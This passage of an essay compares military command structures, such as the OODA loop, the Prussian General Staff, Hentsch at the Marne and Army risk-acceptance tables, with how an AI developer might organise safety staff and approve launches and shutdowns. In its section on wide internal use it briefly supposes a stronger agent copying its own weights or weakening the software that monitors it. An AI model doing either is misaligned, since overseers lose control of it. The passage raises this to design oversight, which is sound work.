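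Defenders can reply that Storr's objection applies to the simple circle, while the 1995 drawing has feedback and shortcuts, which allow several things to happen at once. This seems right, but if there is no separate lap to time, "the faster loop wins" no longer has a clear meaning. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that people can read Boyd's formulation in several ways, and that NATO developed its own cycle partly for this reason. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) accepts the loop as a theory of winning and losing but criticises it as a design for a command system, because it leaves out planning and system delays and so puts too much weight on speed. Brehmer developed a "dynamic" version of the loop to deal with these problems.

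The danger of acting quickly on a wrong picture is harder to fix with a better diagram. Someone who speeds up with a false picture makes more mistakes before noticing that it is wrong. *Command and Control Theory* warns that people who see something themselves usually have a sense of how uncertain it is, but that this sense is lost when they pass the information on. An impressive display can make doubtful information look solid. A green light on a launch dashboard could do the same for a test result that the testers considered shaky.

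Local people can have the wrong picture too. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, General Gavish, who commanded Israel's southern front, sometimes listened to his subordinates' radio networks. In a passage that Boyd quotes from the historian Martin van Creveld, Gavish says this once let him correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a brigadier's headquarters. Delegating more to that headquarters would only have let it make the wrong decision sooner. The brigadier was closer to the fighting, but Gavish could correct him because he had an independent source of information. A chief executive who hears directly from testers has a similar source.

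### The reply that orientation matters more

Many of Boyd's admirers agree that speed alone is not enough. In *OODA Loop* (2010), the operations research society INFORMS complains that people often reduce his work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Grant Hammond, who wrote an earlier study of Boyd, also objects to the common reading of the loop as a way to win by speeding up. In his foreword to Brown and Osinga's book, he says Boyd wanted variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative together.

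*Organic Design for Command and Control*, one of Boyd's briefings, argues that variety and rapidity lead to confusion and finally chaos unless a force also has harmony and initiative. A force with only harmony and initiative becomes rigid and predictable. A company that shortened its release process until its teams no longer knew what the others were doing would be misapplying Boyd's argument.

*Speed versus Quickness* extends the reply with a hypothetical contest between two sides, A and B. B completes its loops faster, but A can follow how B sees the situation, while B cannot follow how A sees it. A therefore controls the pace and shape of the action. The essay argues that Boyd would call A's loop quicker, even though B's takes less time.

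This is a good defence of Boyd, but it comes close to making the theory true by definition. If the side that controls events counts as quicker, the quicker side naturally tends to win. The defence also weakens the case for delegation, because a shorter approval chain saves clock time but improves orientation only if the person at the bottom understands the situation at least as well as the person at the top.

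### AI inside the loop

Armed forces are adding AI to their decision cycles, largely to make them faster. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* separates tools that give commanders a better view of a situation from tools that suggest what to do. It places Thunderforge, a U.S. Defense Department project that brings AI agents into military planning, in the second group. The paper warns that such tools change which choices commanders consider, even though a human still makes the final decision.

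*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* finds a similar change earlier in the loop. An agent that chooses which sources to consult determines what information its commander can reason about, so it takes over part of the right to decide, and this can happen "without an explicit organizational decision".

Together, these two warnings are a reason to distrust some gains in speed. Software that selects the information and proposes the options has done much of the orienting, which Boyd thought was the most important part of the loop. The commander decides quickly because there is less left to think about. Neither work measures how much reflection is lost, and a good tool might give people more time to reflect by taking over routine reading. A shorter decision time alone is not enough to tell whether people are reflecting less or more.

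The same problem could arise at an AI developer. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 test transcripts and gives the head of a launch a one-page summary. The company's rules about who approves the launch have not changed, but the agent now decides which odd results anyone hears about. If testers read a random sample of the transcripts themselves, the process would be slightly slower, but they might notice what the agent left out.

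### When faster is better

Speed is most valuable when the situation will probably change while a decision is delayed, and when the people deciding either understand the situation well or can learn safely by acting. They also need to stay coordinated with everyone their decision affects. Under these conditions, delegation makes sense if most of the delay comes from passing information up and orders down. If most of the delay comes from checking whether the information is true, delegating the decision saves time mainly by skipping the check.

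If attackers find a new way around an AI model's safeguards every day on average, then in the simple model above, a one-day review is worth the wait only if it multiplies the chance of a right decision by about 2.7. If the team on duty is already right more than 37% of the time, it should act at once, because an improvement that large would push the chance above 100%.

When a model that the company has not yet deployed produces a strange test result, the danger in the model stays the same during a review. For the question of whether the model is safe, *r* is therefore close to zero, and almost any check that improves the answer is worth waiting for. Opening the model to a few customers could be a test in Boyd's sense, provided that the company can withdraw it and that the worst plausible result would be tolerable. If the strange result suggests that the model could help someone build a weapon,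 the second condition fails, and a faster loop would only make the mistake happen sooner.

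## How a military staff is built and whom it answers to

A check is worth waiting for only if the people doing it report what they found. Whether they do depends partly on whom they answer to, and on who else will listen if their boss won't. Armies have tried several arrangements, and some caused serious trouble.

### Coordinating, special and personal staff

In a large U.S. Army headquarters, a chief of staff runs the staff's daily work so that the commander doesn't have to. The Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) divides senior staff officers into coordinating, special and personal staff. The Army issued a new edition in 2022, so some details may have changed.

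Coordinating staff officers are the commander's principal assistants, and each covers a broad area such as intelligence, operations or logistics. The operations officer has the widest job because he or she fits everyone's work into a single plan. Special staff officers have narrower skills, such as forecasting the weather or treating animals. In divisions and larger formations, the chief of staff supervises the special staff sections, and a coordinating officer may also oversee them.

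Personal staff officers work directly under the commander and can speak to the commander without going through the chief of staff. They include the chaplain, the senior lawyer and the aide who keeps the commander's diary. They also include the inspector general and the safety officer, whose jobs are most like those of safety staff at an AI company.

An inspector general inspects units, investigates complaints and advises the commander in confidence. U.S. Army regulations require this officer to be on the commander's personal staff. The Army wants the commander to get "continuous, objective, and impartial assessments" of how well the command is working, and an inspector general who reported through the chief of staff could hardly provide them if a complaint was about that officer.

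Every commander from battalion to corps appoints a safety officer, who runs the accident prevention programme, reviews the risk assessments for all operations and recommends ways to reduce the risks. The manual's entry on the job doesn't explain why the safety officer has direct access to the commander, but a plausible reason is that safety officers have to question plans that the operations officer wrote and the chief of staff wants finished. The Army may not always have thought this access necessary. ARSOF History's *The General Staff System*, a summary based on the 1997 manual, names seven posts that a personal staff may include, and safety officer is not among them. Some Army organisations have put safety policy under the same director as the base shop and the mess.

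Direct access to the commander also gives limited protection. The commander decides when personal staff officers must inform the chief of staff, and can put them under the chief of staff's supervision. Direct access is also little help to an inspector general when the commander is the problem. Similarly, a head of safety who reports to the chief executive can bypass a product head, but not a chief executive who is determined to launch. To check the chief executive, a company needs someone who can go to the board, as internal auditors do.

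The Army's red team officer, by contrast, belongs to the special staff, so the officer's criticism normally goes through the chief of staff. This officer challenges assumptions and looks for weaknesses in plans. The arrangement has some merit because criticism is most useful while the planners can still change the plan. The danger is that a chief of staff in a hurry will leave out the awkward parts. AI companies also have red teams, which attack a model to find its flaws. They could reduce this danger by sending the full findings to the final decision-maker as well as to the engineers.

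### The Prussian adviser with two superiors

Many Prussian generals owed their commands to noble birth, a problem few companies share. After Napoleon defeated the Prussians at Jena in 1806, the reformer Gerhard von Scharnhorst wanted to open senior posts to trained officers of any background. He knew he could not abolish the privileges of birth, so he set out to give aristocratic commanders educated advisers.

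These advisers belonged to the General Staff, some at its centre in Berlin and others with corps and divisions in the field. A General Staff officer in the field worked for the local commander but also answered to the chief of the General Staff, and his career would probably take him back to Berlin. By the late nineteenth century, the War Academy admitted about 100 officers a year, roughly 30 passed its final examination, and between five and eight of those eventually won a permanent place on the General Staff. An officer who had come through this selection and was likely to return to Berlin had less reason than most to tell a prince what he wanted to hear.

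The adviser could raise any matter and keep pressing until the commander decided, and the commander had to listen. August von Gneisenau, who took over the staff in 1813, also let General Staff officers in major formations write directly to the chief of the General Staff about their own areas of work. From corps level upwards, chiefs of staff shared responsibility for their commanders' decisions. If they disagreed with a decision, an unwritten rule let them record their opinion in the war diary. They had no veto, though, and had to carry out the commander's decision loyally once it was made.

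Staff officers in the field also kept the centre informed. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985), a study of how commanders have used aides and liaison officers, describes how the elder Moltke placed trusted General Staff officers with each field army. They sent him frank private letters about bottlenecks and morale alongside the official reports.

In 1938, General Franz Halder weakened staff advisers by restricting their right to record dissent. They had had too much power during the First World War, when Generals Falkenhayn and Ludendorff increasingly dealt with the armies' chiefs of staff instead of their commanders, and held the chiefs of staff to account for mistakes. This turned a channel for advice into a second chain of command, in an army that already had too many centres of power. *Military decision-making in Wilhelmine Germany* describes rival authorities that often competed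 directly.

An AI company could make the same mistake. Suppose a safety engineer works on a deployment team run by the head of product, but the head of safety decides the engineer's pay. If the head of safety blames the engineer for every launch that goes badly, the engineer will soon want a veto over launches, and the head of product will be running the team in name only.

The Prussian system also relied on commanders who were used to staff officers pressing their advice. When German General Staff officers later served in NATO headquarters, they did the same with allied commanders, who often took it for insubordination. Giving safety engineers a formal right to object probably won't achieve much if product heads regard every objection as disloyal.

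### Lieutenant Colonel Hentsch at the Marne

By 8 September 1914, the German supreme command had lost track of the battle. The younger Moltke, a nephew of the elder, was in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from his First Army near Paris, and wireless messages took eight to twelve hours to arrive. So he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, who headed an intelligence section, to visit five armies and find out what was happening, a round trip of 400 miles by car. He gave Hentsch his instructions orally.

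*The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 2024), a reprint of a 1922 article, includes the findings of a 1917 German inquiry. According to the inquiry, Hentsch could give binding orders only if the armies on the right wing had already started to retreat. In that case he was to direct the retreat to close a gap between the First and Second Armies. Hentsch remembered having much broader power, writing that he could order the whole army back to a specified line "in case of necessity", in the name of the supreme command.

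Hentsch spent the night of 8 September at the headquarters of the Second Army, whose commander decided early the next morning to withdraw. Hentsch agreed, then drove on to the First Army. That afternoon, after talking with its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, he cited his powers and ordered that army to retreat too.

The argument over who was to blame lasted for years. In *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914*, von Kluck, the First Army's commander, insisted that the supreme command had imposed the decision on him. Peyton March, the U.S. Army's chief of staff, was amazed that senior generals had obeyed "a perfectly unknown lieutenant colonel" who far exceeded his authority. *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), a blog history of the battle, reports that March suggested the Allies put up a monument to Hentsch.

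Hentsch had once served under Kuhl, so March was wrong to call him unknown. Edmonds explains that since the war of 1870 the army had expected officers from supreme headquarters to explain orders and, if necessary, to give them. Only days earlier, Hentsch had brought the First Army an order to turn towards Paris and told its staff that there was no need to hurry. Kuhl would have known that this was normal. The army had let staff officers amend orders informally for more than forty years, so it had little reason to be surprised when one of them gave a major order.

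The inquiry cleared Hentsch because a retreat had begun before he used his power, and it left historians to decide whether the retreat was necessary. But even as the inquiry narrowly defined it, his authority depended on an event he could influence. The inquiry found that the Second Army's commander had decided independently to retreat. That may be true, but he decided after Hentsch, as the supreme command's representative, had spent the night at his headquarters, and nobody can now tell how much their conversations affected the decision.

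If a team at an AI company doubts a visitor's authority, it can check by phone in minutes, but it has to be willing to. Suppose someone from the central safety team visits before a launch and says the chief executive would probably want a delay. The product head might take this as advice, an order or a bluff, and later remember it as whichever is most convenient. A short written note could prevent this if it states what the visitor may decide and in what circumstances, and if both sides have a copy.

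### The directed telescope

Hentsch set out as a "directed telescope", a commander's trusted observer, and ended up giving orders. The historian Martin van Creveld coined the term, but the practice is much older.

Napoleon's generals sent him plenty of reports, but they often left out morale and the quality of leadership, or gave a biased account of them. So he sent his aides to look. He told one of them, Lebrun, to visit a corps and report on its infantry, artillery, stores, hospitals and rumours. Ulysses Grant used four lieutenant colonels from his staff of only fourteen for similar work. Before the Battle of Petersburg, he asked them to question him about his orders until they knew what he would want in any situation that might arise. He dined with them every night and learned things about his army that the formal reports had missed.

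Griffin blames some of the worst British failures of the First World War on the lack of such observers. At the Somme, the high command relied on telegraph and telephone reports from divisional headquarters, which were too far back to know what was going on. The army suffered almost 60,000 casualties in a day, and the high command took days to grasp how bad it was. Observers would surely have brought the news sooner, though General Haig might still have stuck to his plan.

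The main drawback is a loss of trust. The French commander Joseph Joffre sent captains and majors to check whether units were carrying out his orders. They reported directly to him, and many commanders lost their posts as a result. That gave commanders a reason to control what the visiting officers saw. Observation can also make people timid. Abel argues in *Controlling C3* that officers act less boldly when they know that someone 6,000 miles away can overrule them. An article in Small Wars Journal about drones and body cameras adds that even the possibility of being watched can change how people behave.

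Some armies found ways to limit the damage. In the First World War, the Germans assigned each visiting General Staff officer a stretch of front and a questionnaire about morale, supplies and fortifications. The officers came every week, and the units gradually accepted them and spoke more candidly. Colonel George Marshall, then in charge of operations for the American First Army, asked his observers for much less. He sent junior officers forward with the attacking divisions, each with six pigeons to release at set times. The pigeons mostly carried the position of the front line and a few words about the fighting. These reports were useful to Marshall but would have given him little basis for dismissing anyone.

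These cases are better evidence of how the practice works than of how much it helps, because Griffin chose them partly according to what his college's library held, and Napoleon and Grant had other advantages besides good aides. Still, they suggest that a chief executive could send the same person to the same teams every month to read raw test results and talk to the testers. That person should have no say over anyone's pay, and should show the team the report before sending it.

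### AI-assisted staffs

Commanders can use observers to bypass the staff, or they can keep the staff small. In a nineteenth-century passage reprinted in *Sherman on Staffs*, General Sherman complained that a bulky staff meant "slowness of action, and indecision", and he recommended Grant's small staff as a model.

AI has revived the complaint. Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that a staff system inherited from Napoleon is too slow for wars in which AI agents work in milliseconds. Jensen's article in The Conversation, *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), describes a "Napoleonic staff trap" of adding more people to solve more complex problems.

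The study proposes three alternatives. One, the *Networked Staff*, keeps today's sections but shrinks them and gives each an AI agent. The intelligence agent might pass the enemy's likely moves to the artillery agent, which would look for targets and check them against the ammunition stock. People review the results before they reach the commander. The design could fail if the links between agents break, and the human review may slow it down.

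In a *Relational Staff*, groups of agents draw up complete rival plans within seconds, and a human, probably the commander, chooses one. One group might plan to defend a piece of ground while another plans to strike first. This gives the commander real alternatives, but a commander without enough experience or judgment may not know what to ask.

An *Adaptive Staff* organises people around planning, carrying out and assessing an operation, rather than by speciality. A small team works with a planning agent, and other agents keep correcting the plans as supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely movements change.

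Jensen and Strohmeyer held three workshops with experienced officers and tested each design against three campaigns taken from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a long-range firepower strike and a landing. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to evaluate the designs. All three ranked the Adaptive Staff first, and it scored highest in every scenario. They also report that small staffs with feedback loops produced more workable options than large traditional ones, and did so faster.

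This is a reason to run experiments, the study's main recommendation, but only a weak reason to reorganise a headquarters. The ranking consists of language models' predictions, and models trained on similar text may well agree for reasons unrelated to war. The Defense Department's AI office also paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, a company that makes AI tools for military planners.

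One of those tools, Donovan, did badly in a wargame at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that a team asked Donovan for a plan and got one that ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players noticed half an hour into the game, but one of them still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that AI agents are not yet good enough to justify major changes to the staff, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

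Donovan was running GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so the episode shows little about what AI can do now. The player's reaction may be a more lasting problem. People have even less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right, so they may miss its rare mistakes.

Replacing advisers with AI also leaves open whose interests the advice serves. An agent can't lose a bonus for unwelcome advice, but somebody writes its instructions and decides who sees its output. If a deployment team controls the agent that reviews its launches, the team could get lenient reviews without pressuring an employee.

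### Four places to put safety staff

An AI company could copy any of four arrangements from these examples, though the comparison is only an inference. Independence probably matters more for safety staff than for a military staff, because safety staff sometimes have to argue against doing something, while a military staff mostly helps its commander do it.

| Arrangement | Who directs daily work | Who decides pay and promotion | Nearest military example |
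|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | Product head | Product head | A commander's coordinating staff |
| Central | Head of safety | Head of safety | General Staff officers in Berlin |
| Embedded, with a second reporting line | Product head | Head of safety | Prussian General Staff officers in the field |
| Direct access to the top | Chief executive | Chief executive | Inspector general |

**Embedded** safety staff sit in the deployment team and hear about problems early. An engineer who learns that a planned feature will let a model send emails unsupervised can suggest a safer design before the change would delay the launch. But the person who most wants the launch also decides the engineer's bonus. Even an engineer who doesn't care about money may come to see things as the team does after working with it for a year. And if each team has its own safety engineer, teams may end up with different standards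 for what is safe enough.

A **central** team can apply one standard to every launch and is harder for a product head to pressure. It also makes better use of rare skills, since a company may employ only a few people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Its weakness is that it is far from the daily work. It may not hear about the email feature until June, and may then learn only what the deployment team chooses to pass on, much like the high command at the Somme. A central team therefore needs the right to see raw test results and talk to engineers without asking permission.

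A **second reporting line** is meant to combine early knowledge with independence. The engineer works in the deployment team every day, but the head of safety decides the engineer's pay and hears about disagreements. The engineer then has two bosses, who may give conflicting instructions, and the team may stop talking freely in front of someone who reports elsewhere. The head of safety may also start running the team from a distance, as Ludendorff did. It would help to agree in advance that the product head sets the engineer's daily tasks and the head of safety sets the standards for testing. The company could also let the engineer attach a written disagreement to the launch decision, as in the war diary. This takes almost no effort, but it does little good unless someone senior reads the disagreement.

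**Direct access to the chief executive** lets staff deliver a serious warning without going through managers who might soften it. A company can set up a small safety office that reports to the chief executive, or give safety staff in other departments the right of direct access. Access works best when people use it rarely, because a chief executive who hears about every disputed test result will soon stop paying attention, and an engineer who goes over a manager's head still has to work with that manager. Access doesn't help if the chief executive has already decided to ignore the risk.

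A second reporting line, with direct access for serious warnings, seems the most promising choice for a company with enough safety staff. The people closest to a model would then learn about problems early without their pay depending on the launch. A company with only five safety specialists and ten deployment teams should probably keep the specialists together. Under either arrangement, the product head can listen to a warning and launch anyway, unless the company has given someone else the right to refuse the risk.

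## Who may accept which risk

A U.S. Army captain can usually choose a convoy's route and speed, but may need a general's permission to make the trip if it would still be very dangerous after every sensible precaution. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021) describes managing risk as an integral part of mission command, but the Army also grades risks by size and reserves decisions about the bigger ones for senior ranks. The risk acceptance authority is the rank or office with the right to go ahead despite a known remaining risk.

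An AI company could use the same idea to decide what happens after a warning. Its head of safety might speak to the chief executive every day and still not know whose approval a product head needs to launch despite one.

### From hazard to signature

The Army's process has five steps. In the first, planners identify the hazard: they ask why something would go wrong and keep asking why until they run out of answers. In one Army example, the hazard is a wet road, which can make a vehicle skid and hit a tree.

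Next, they rate the accident's probability and severity separately. As a rough guide, an accident is "frequent" if about 500 exposures to the hazard would produce one, and "likely" if it would take about 1,000. Under *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program* (2023), the Army's safety regulation, an accident is "catastrophic" if it kills or totally disables even one person, or costs at least $2.5 million. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

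| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026) has the same matrix, except that its last column is "rarely".

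In the third step, planners choose controls, such as a lower speed limit, and rate the risk again. Suppose they first rated a fatal crash "likely", which makes the risk extremely high. If driving slowly reduces the likelihood to "seldom", the remaining risk is high. To reduce the risk to medium, they would have to make a fatal crash "unlikely", or protect the crew so well that the worst plausible result is a severe injury. Someone then has to decide whether the trip is worth the remaining risk. Anyone who can't reduce the risk to a level the commander will tolerate must pass the decision up the chain of command.

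In the last two steps, the unit puts the controls in place and checks that they work. The Army warns that the lower risk rating holds only if soldiers apply the controls, and that people tend to neglect them after a long run without accidents. Staff at an AI company could similarly neglect a monitoring system that hasn't caught anything for a year.

### Who signs for what

The Army has no single list of who may accept which risk. Its 2023 regulation requires each major command to publish its own list. The Department of the Air Force also rejects a single standard, but it forbids commanders to hand a risk decision to someone junior merely for convenience. It allows exceptions when a delay could endanger lives, resources or equipment.

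The rules for developing new equipment are more uniform. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) names the officials who must accept a known hazard before the equipment exposes anyone to it. The table lists these officials beside the acceptance levels at one U.S. Army garrison.

| Remaining risk | Operations at one garrison | Equipment in development |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | A general ("extremely high") | The service's head of acquisition ("high") |
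| Second level | The garrison commander ("high") | The executive over a group of programs ("serious") |
| Medium | The director responsible for the work | The program manager |
| Low | The director, or a supervisor with written authority | The program manager |

"High" is the worst level in one system and the second worst in the other, so a company that borrows these labels should define them.

The table lists only managers responsible for the work, not safety specialists. Specialists can rate a risk and propose controls, but someone responsible for the whole job accepts it. Under the same rule, an AI company's head of safety would rate the risk of a launch, and an executive senior to the product head would accept or refuse it.

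A representative of the future users must also formally agree to accept equipment risks at the top two levels. This check is sensible because the users, unlike the program manager, will be exposed to the danger. AI companies have no obvious equivalent of this representative for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since most of the people at risk are not customers. An outside evaluator could partly serve this role, but the public hasn't chosen one to accept risks on its behalf.

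These rules are based on the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, which defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further precautions. No measurement can show how much danger a benefit justifies, so this definition is fairly reasonable even though it sounds circular. It also makes the choice of authority very important.

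A risk may also need to be accepted more than once. A passage of the standard in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* requires the authority to accept the revised risk if accidents or users' reports show that a risk is larger or smaller than people thought. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on the standard, lists tests, first use in the field and later use as separate scenarios. An AI company could likewise treat permission to test a model internally as separate from permission to release it.

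Copying the Army's matrix itself would be a mistake, because its catastrophic row starts at one death and has no upper limit. A pandemic that someone might start with a model's help would be in the same row as a fatal road accident. If planners rated the pandemic "unlikely", the risk would be medium, and under the garrison's rules a civilian director could accept it. An AI company would need extra rows for thousands and millions of deaths, and only the board should be able to accept risks in the top rows, however low their probability.

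The probability columns also work badly for a popular model. If it answers 100 million requests a day, a failure that happens once in a million requests will happen about 100 times a day. Almost any known failure would then be "frequent", so the risk level would depend mostly on severity.

### Nuclear weapons and the always/never problem

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the difficulty of controlling them the "always/never" problem. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a disobedient officer.

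Tighter central control makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. Many American weapons have coded locks, so a thief or a rogue crew can't set one off without the code. But a crew with a lawful order can't either if the code never arrives, perhaps because an enemy has destroyed the headquarters that holds it. Similarly, an extra approval gives someone another chance to stop a wrongful launch but adds another step that can fail during a rightful one.

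In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower moved in the other direction by authorising some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they couldn't reach him. This made it harder for a surprise attack to prevent a response, but it gave more people the power to start a nuclear war. Better engineering, such as communications that survive an attack, can reduce both risks, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between them.

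With a dangerous AI model, preventing a mistaken release ("never") matters much more than ensuring that a justified release happens on time ("always"). If a release comes a month late, the company loses money and its customers lose a month of use, which they can usually bear. Shutdown is the opposite case, because it must work every time a model misbehaves, while a mistaken shutdown usually interrupts service for only a few hours. So it makes sense to require several people to agree to a release, but to let any one of several people order a shutdown. The main exception is a model that hospitals or power companies depend on, where a mistaken shutdown could be dangerous too.

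### Which decisions to delegate

These cases suggest delegating decisions that are reversible, local and frequent, and reserving for senior people those that are irreversible, far-reaching and rare. A subordinate's mistake does less harm if it can be reversed. If a decision's effects are local, the subordinate can probably see most of what matters. And if a decision comes up often, senior people won't have time to make it well.

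Military practice fits this rule only partly. A soldier can't undo a shot, but may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. Senior leaders therefore use rules of engagement to set out in advance when soldiers may fire, and soldiers judge whether the situation qualifies. Executives at an AI company could likewise write rules for the person on duty to apply to urgent decisions, such as whether to warn the police about a user who seems about to hurt someone.

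Reversibility is also less clear-cut than it looks. A company can restore an old version of a model in minutes, but that doesn't undo the harm in the meantime. Roughly:

**Harm before reversal = harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to undo)**

Suppose a bad change harms ten people an hour, and the company takes 48 hours to notice it and one hour to undo it. The change harms 490 people, and undoing it instantly once noticed would have spared only ten of them. So a decision is reversible enough to delegate only if the company would notice a mistake quickly.

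The U.S. Army tells commanders that several low risks may together make a mission medium risk. Similarly, if ten product teams each loosen a safeguard slightly, each change might deserve approval by itself, but somebody senior should review the combined risk.

### Lowered ratings, new dangers and ignorant seniors

The most obvious weakness of this system is that whoever rates a risk also influences who has to approve it. In the matrix, lowering the probability rating by one step lowers the level of risk in eight of 16 cases, and lowering the severity rating by one step does so in ten of 15. A product head who doesn't want to wait for the chief executive may only need to argue that a critical failure is "seldom" rather than "occasional".

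It is hard to tell how often this happens in armies. An article on a U.S. Army website says the risk management process "is not working effectively", but it suggests the causes are poor education and failures within a unit, not dishonest ratings. Even so, an AI company has good reason to let safety staff do the rating, with the product head free to object in writing. It can also send some decisions up on the basis of plain facts, whatever their rating. For example, a decision to publish a model's weights could always go to the board.

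The probability of a new danger is harder to estimate, because planners rely partly on similar past events, and a new capability may not have any. Testing only partly helps. A model that fails once in every 500 uses, which the Army would call "frequent", has about a 14% chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without failing. Real attackers also keep trying until something works. When nobody can defend a probability with evidence, choosing the approver by severity alone would be safer.

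The third objection is that senior people may know less about the situation. The Department of the Air Force wants risk decisions to go to people with both authority and knowledge of the situation, but sometimes no one has both. For example, the planners in Nebraska who sent B-52s over Hanoi on predictable routes had the authority but didn't know enough about the situation.

Passing a decision up can still make sense when the senior person knows less about the hazard. The Army wants whoever accepts a risk to have the resources to reduce it, and a chief executive can postpone a launch or hire more testers when a product head can't. The chief executive also has to consider harm outside the product head's department. The testers should present their results in person so that their knowledge isn't lost on the way up. If the chief executive still can't understand the results, that is a good reason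 to wait.

### Four decisions at an AI company

The table illustrates these ideas with an imaginary company, and its time limits are guesses. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

| Decision | Who may accept the risk | Time to decide | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the system prompt | Leader of the deployment team | 4 hours | Try it on 1% of users |
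| Routine model update | Product head, after seeing the safety staff's results | 2 working days | Wait, and tell the chief executive |
| Wide internal use of a stronger model | Chief executive, if the heads of safety and security agree | 1 week | Keep the model within the test group |
| Release of a model with dangerous capabilities | Board, with written advice from the head of safety | 30 days | Don't release |

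Prompt changes are frequent and easy to undo, so they can go ahead unless someone objects. But some are more serious than the name suggests, such as a new prompt that tells a model to make payments without asking the customer first. Any member of the safety staff should therefore be able to move a decision down the table to a more senior approver, and only that approver should be able to send it back.

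A routine update can change a model's behaviour in many small ways, so the product head needs test results before accepting it. The decision can stay with the product head as long as the company keeps the old version ready and watches for problems.

The risks of wide internal use may not be local, even though no customers are involved. A stronger model that works as an agent throughout the company might be able to copy its own weights or weaken the software that monitors it, and the company might not notice in time. The head of security has to agree because the security staff would have to live with the result, just as future users have to agree to the risks of a new vehicle.

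For the last three decisions, the deadline should start running only when the required tests are complete. Otherwise a team could hand over incomplete evidence and use the deadline to press for an answer. Approval should lapse if the company changes the model, weakens a safeguard or gives the model new tools. These limits should not delay an emergency restriction, which the person on duty can impose immediately and explain afterwards.

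The board is probably the weakest part of this scheme. It meets rarely, and many of its members may not be able to judge a test report on biological weapons. It would need a technical adviser who doesn't work for the chief executive, and enough time to question the testers before it votes.

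## What models and experiments say about central and delegated decisions

Each approval that a company requires before a launch stops some bad launches and some good ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares these two effects using a simple model in which reviewers judge projects and sometimes get them wrong. In what the paper calls a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one reviewer approves it, while in a hierarchy every reviewer must approve it. A polyarchy is a rough model of delegation, because each reviewer can approve a project without asking anyone. A hierarchy is closer to central control, because the top level sees only what the lower levels have passed and has the final say.

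### One approval or two

Suppose that two reviewers each approve 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If either reviewer can approve a project alone, it fails only when both reject it. That happens to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of good projects and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of bad ones, so 99% of good projects and 51% of bad ones pass. If both must approve, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones pass.

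The better rule depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. The table shows the net gain from 100 proposals, half of them good, if each good launch adds one unit.

| Loss from one bad launch | Either can approve | Both must approve | All five must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 44.4 | 39.6 | 29.5 |
| 1 unit | 24.0 | 36.0 | 29.4 |
| 20 units | −460.5 | −49.5 | 27.1 |

In general, letting either reviewer approve is better only if:

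**(share of bad projects × loss from a bad one) ÷ (share of good projects × gain from a good one) < 0.43**

The looser rule passes 18 percentage points more of the good projects and 42 points more of the bad ones, and dividing 18 by 42 gives the 0.43. If half the projects are good, a second approval is worthwhile when the harm from a bad launch exceeds 43% of the benefit from a good one. If 90% are good, the harm has to be nearly four times the benefit. The harm from a bad change to a chatbot's tone is probably below both thresholds, and the harm from launching a model that might help someone build a weapon is far above them.

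When a bad launch costs 20 times what a good one earns, even a company that requires two approvals loses money and would do better to launch nothing. For this case, the formula in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) puts the best number of levels in a hierarchy at about five, if reviews cost nothing. The paper also shows that a committee should require more approvals when the projects it reviews are worse.

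In a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only what the first has passed, so with these numbers the average proposal needs 1.6 reviews instead of 2. But the second review has to wait for the first. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee whose members all review at once causes the least delay and a hierarchy the most. A company that wants both its safety and security staff to approve a release could therefore have them review it at the same time, though some effort will be wasted when one group rejects a release.

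By the same arithmetic, a company misses far fewer necessary shutdowns if any one of several people can order one. If two people would each independently order 90% of the necessary shutdowns, together they would miss only 1%.

The quality of reviewers also depends on who appoints them. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A company whose chief executive picks every reviewer may judge risks very well under one chief executive and badly under the next.

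### When reviewers make the same mistakes

It is convenient but optimistic to assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, because two reviewers at the same company may have trained together and may be reading the same test report.

Suppose that half the time the second reviewer ends up with the first one's verdict, and otherwise judges independently. If both must approve, 19.5% of bad projects get through instead of 9%, so the second review stops half as many as it would if it were fully independent. A less skilled reviewer who is fully independent would do better. Even if she passes 40% of bad projects on her own, only 12% get past both reviewers.

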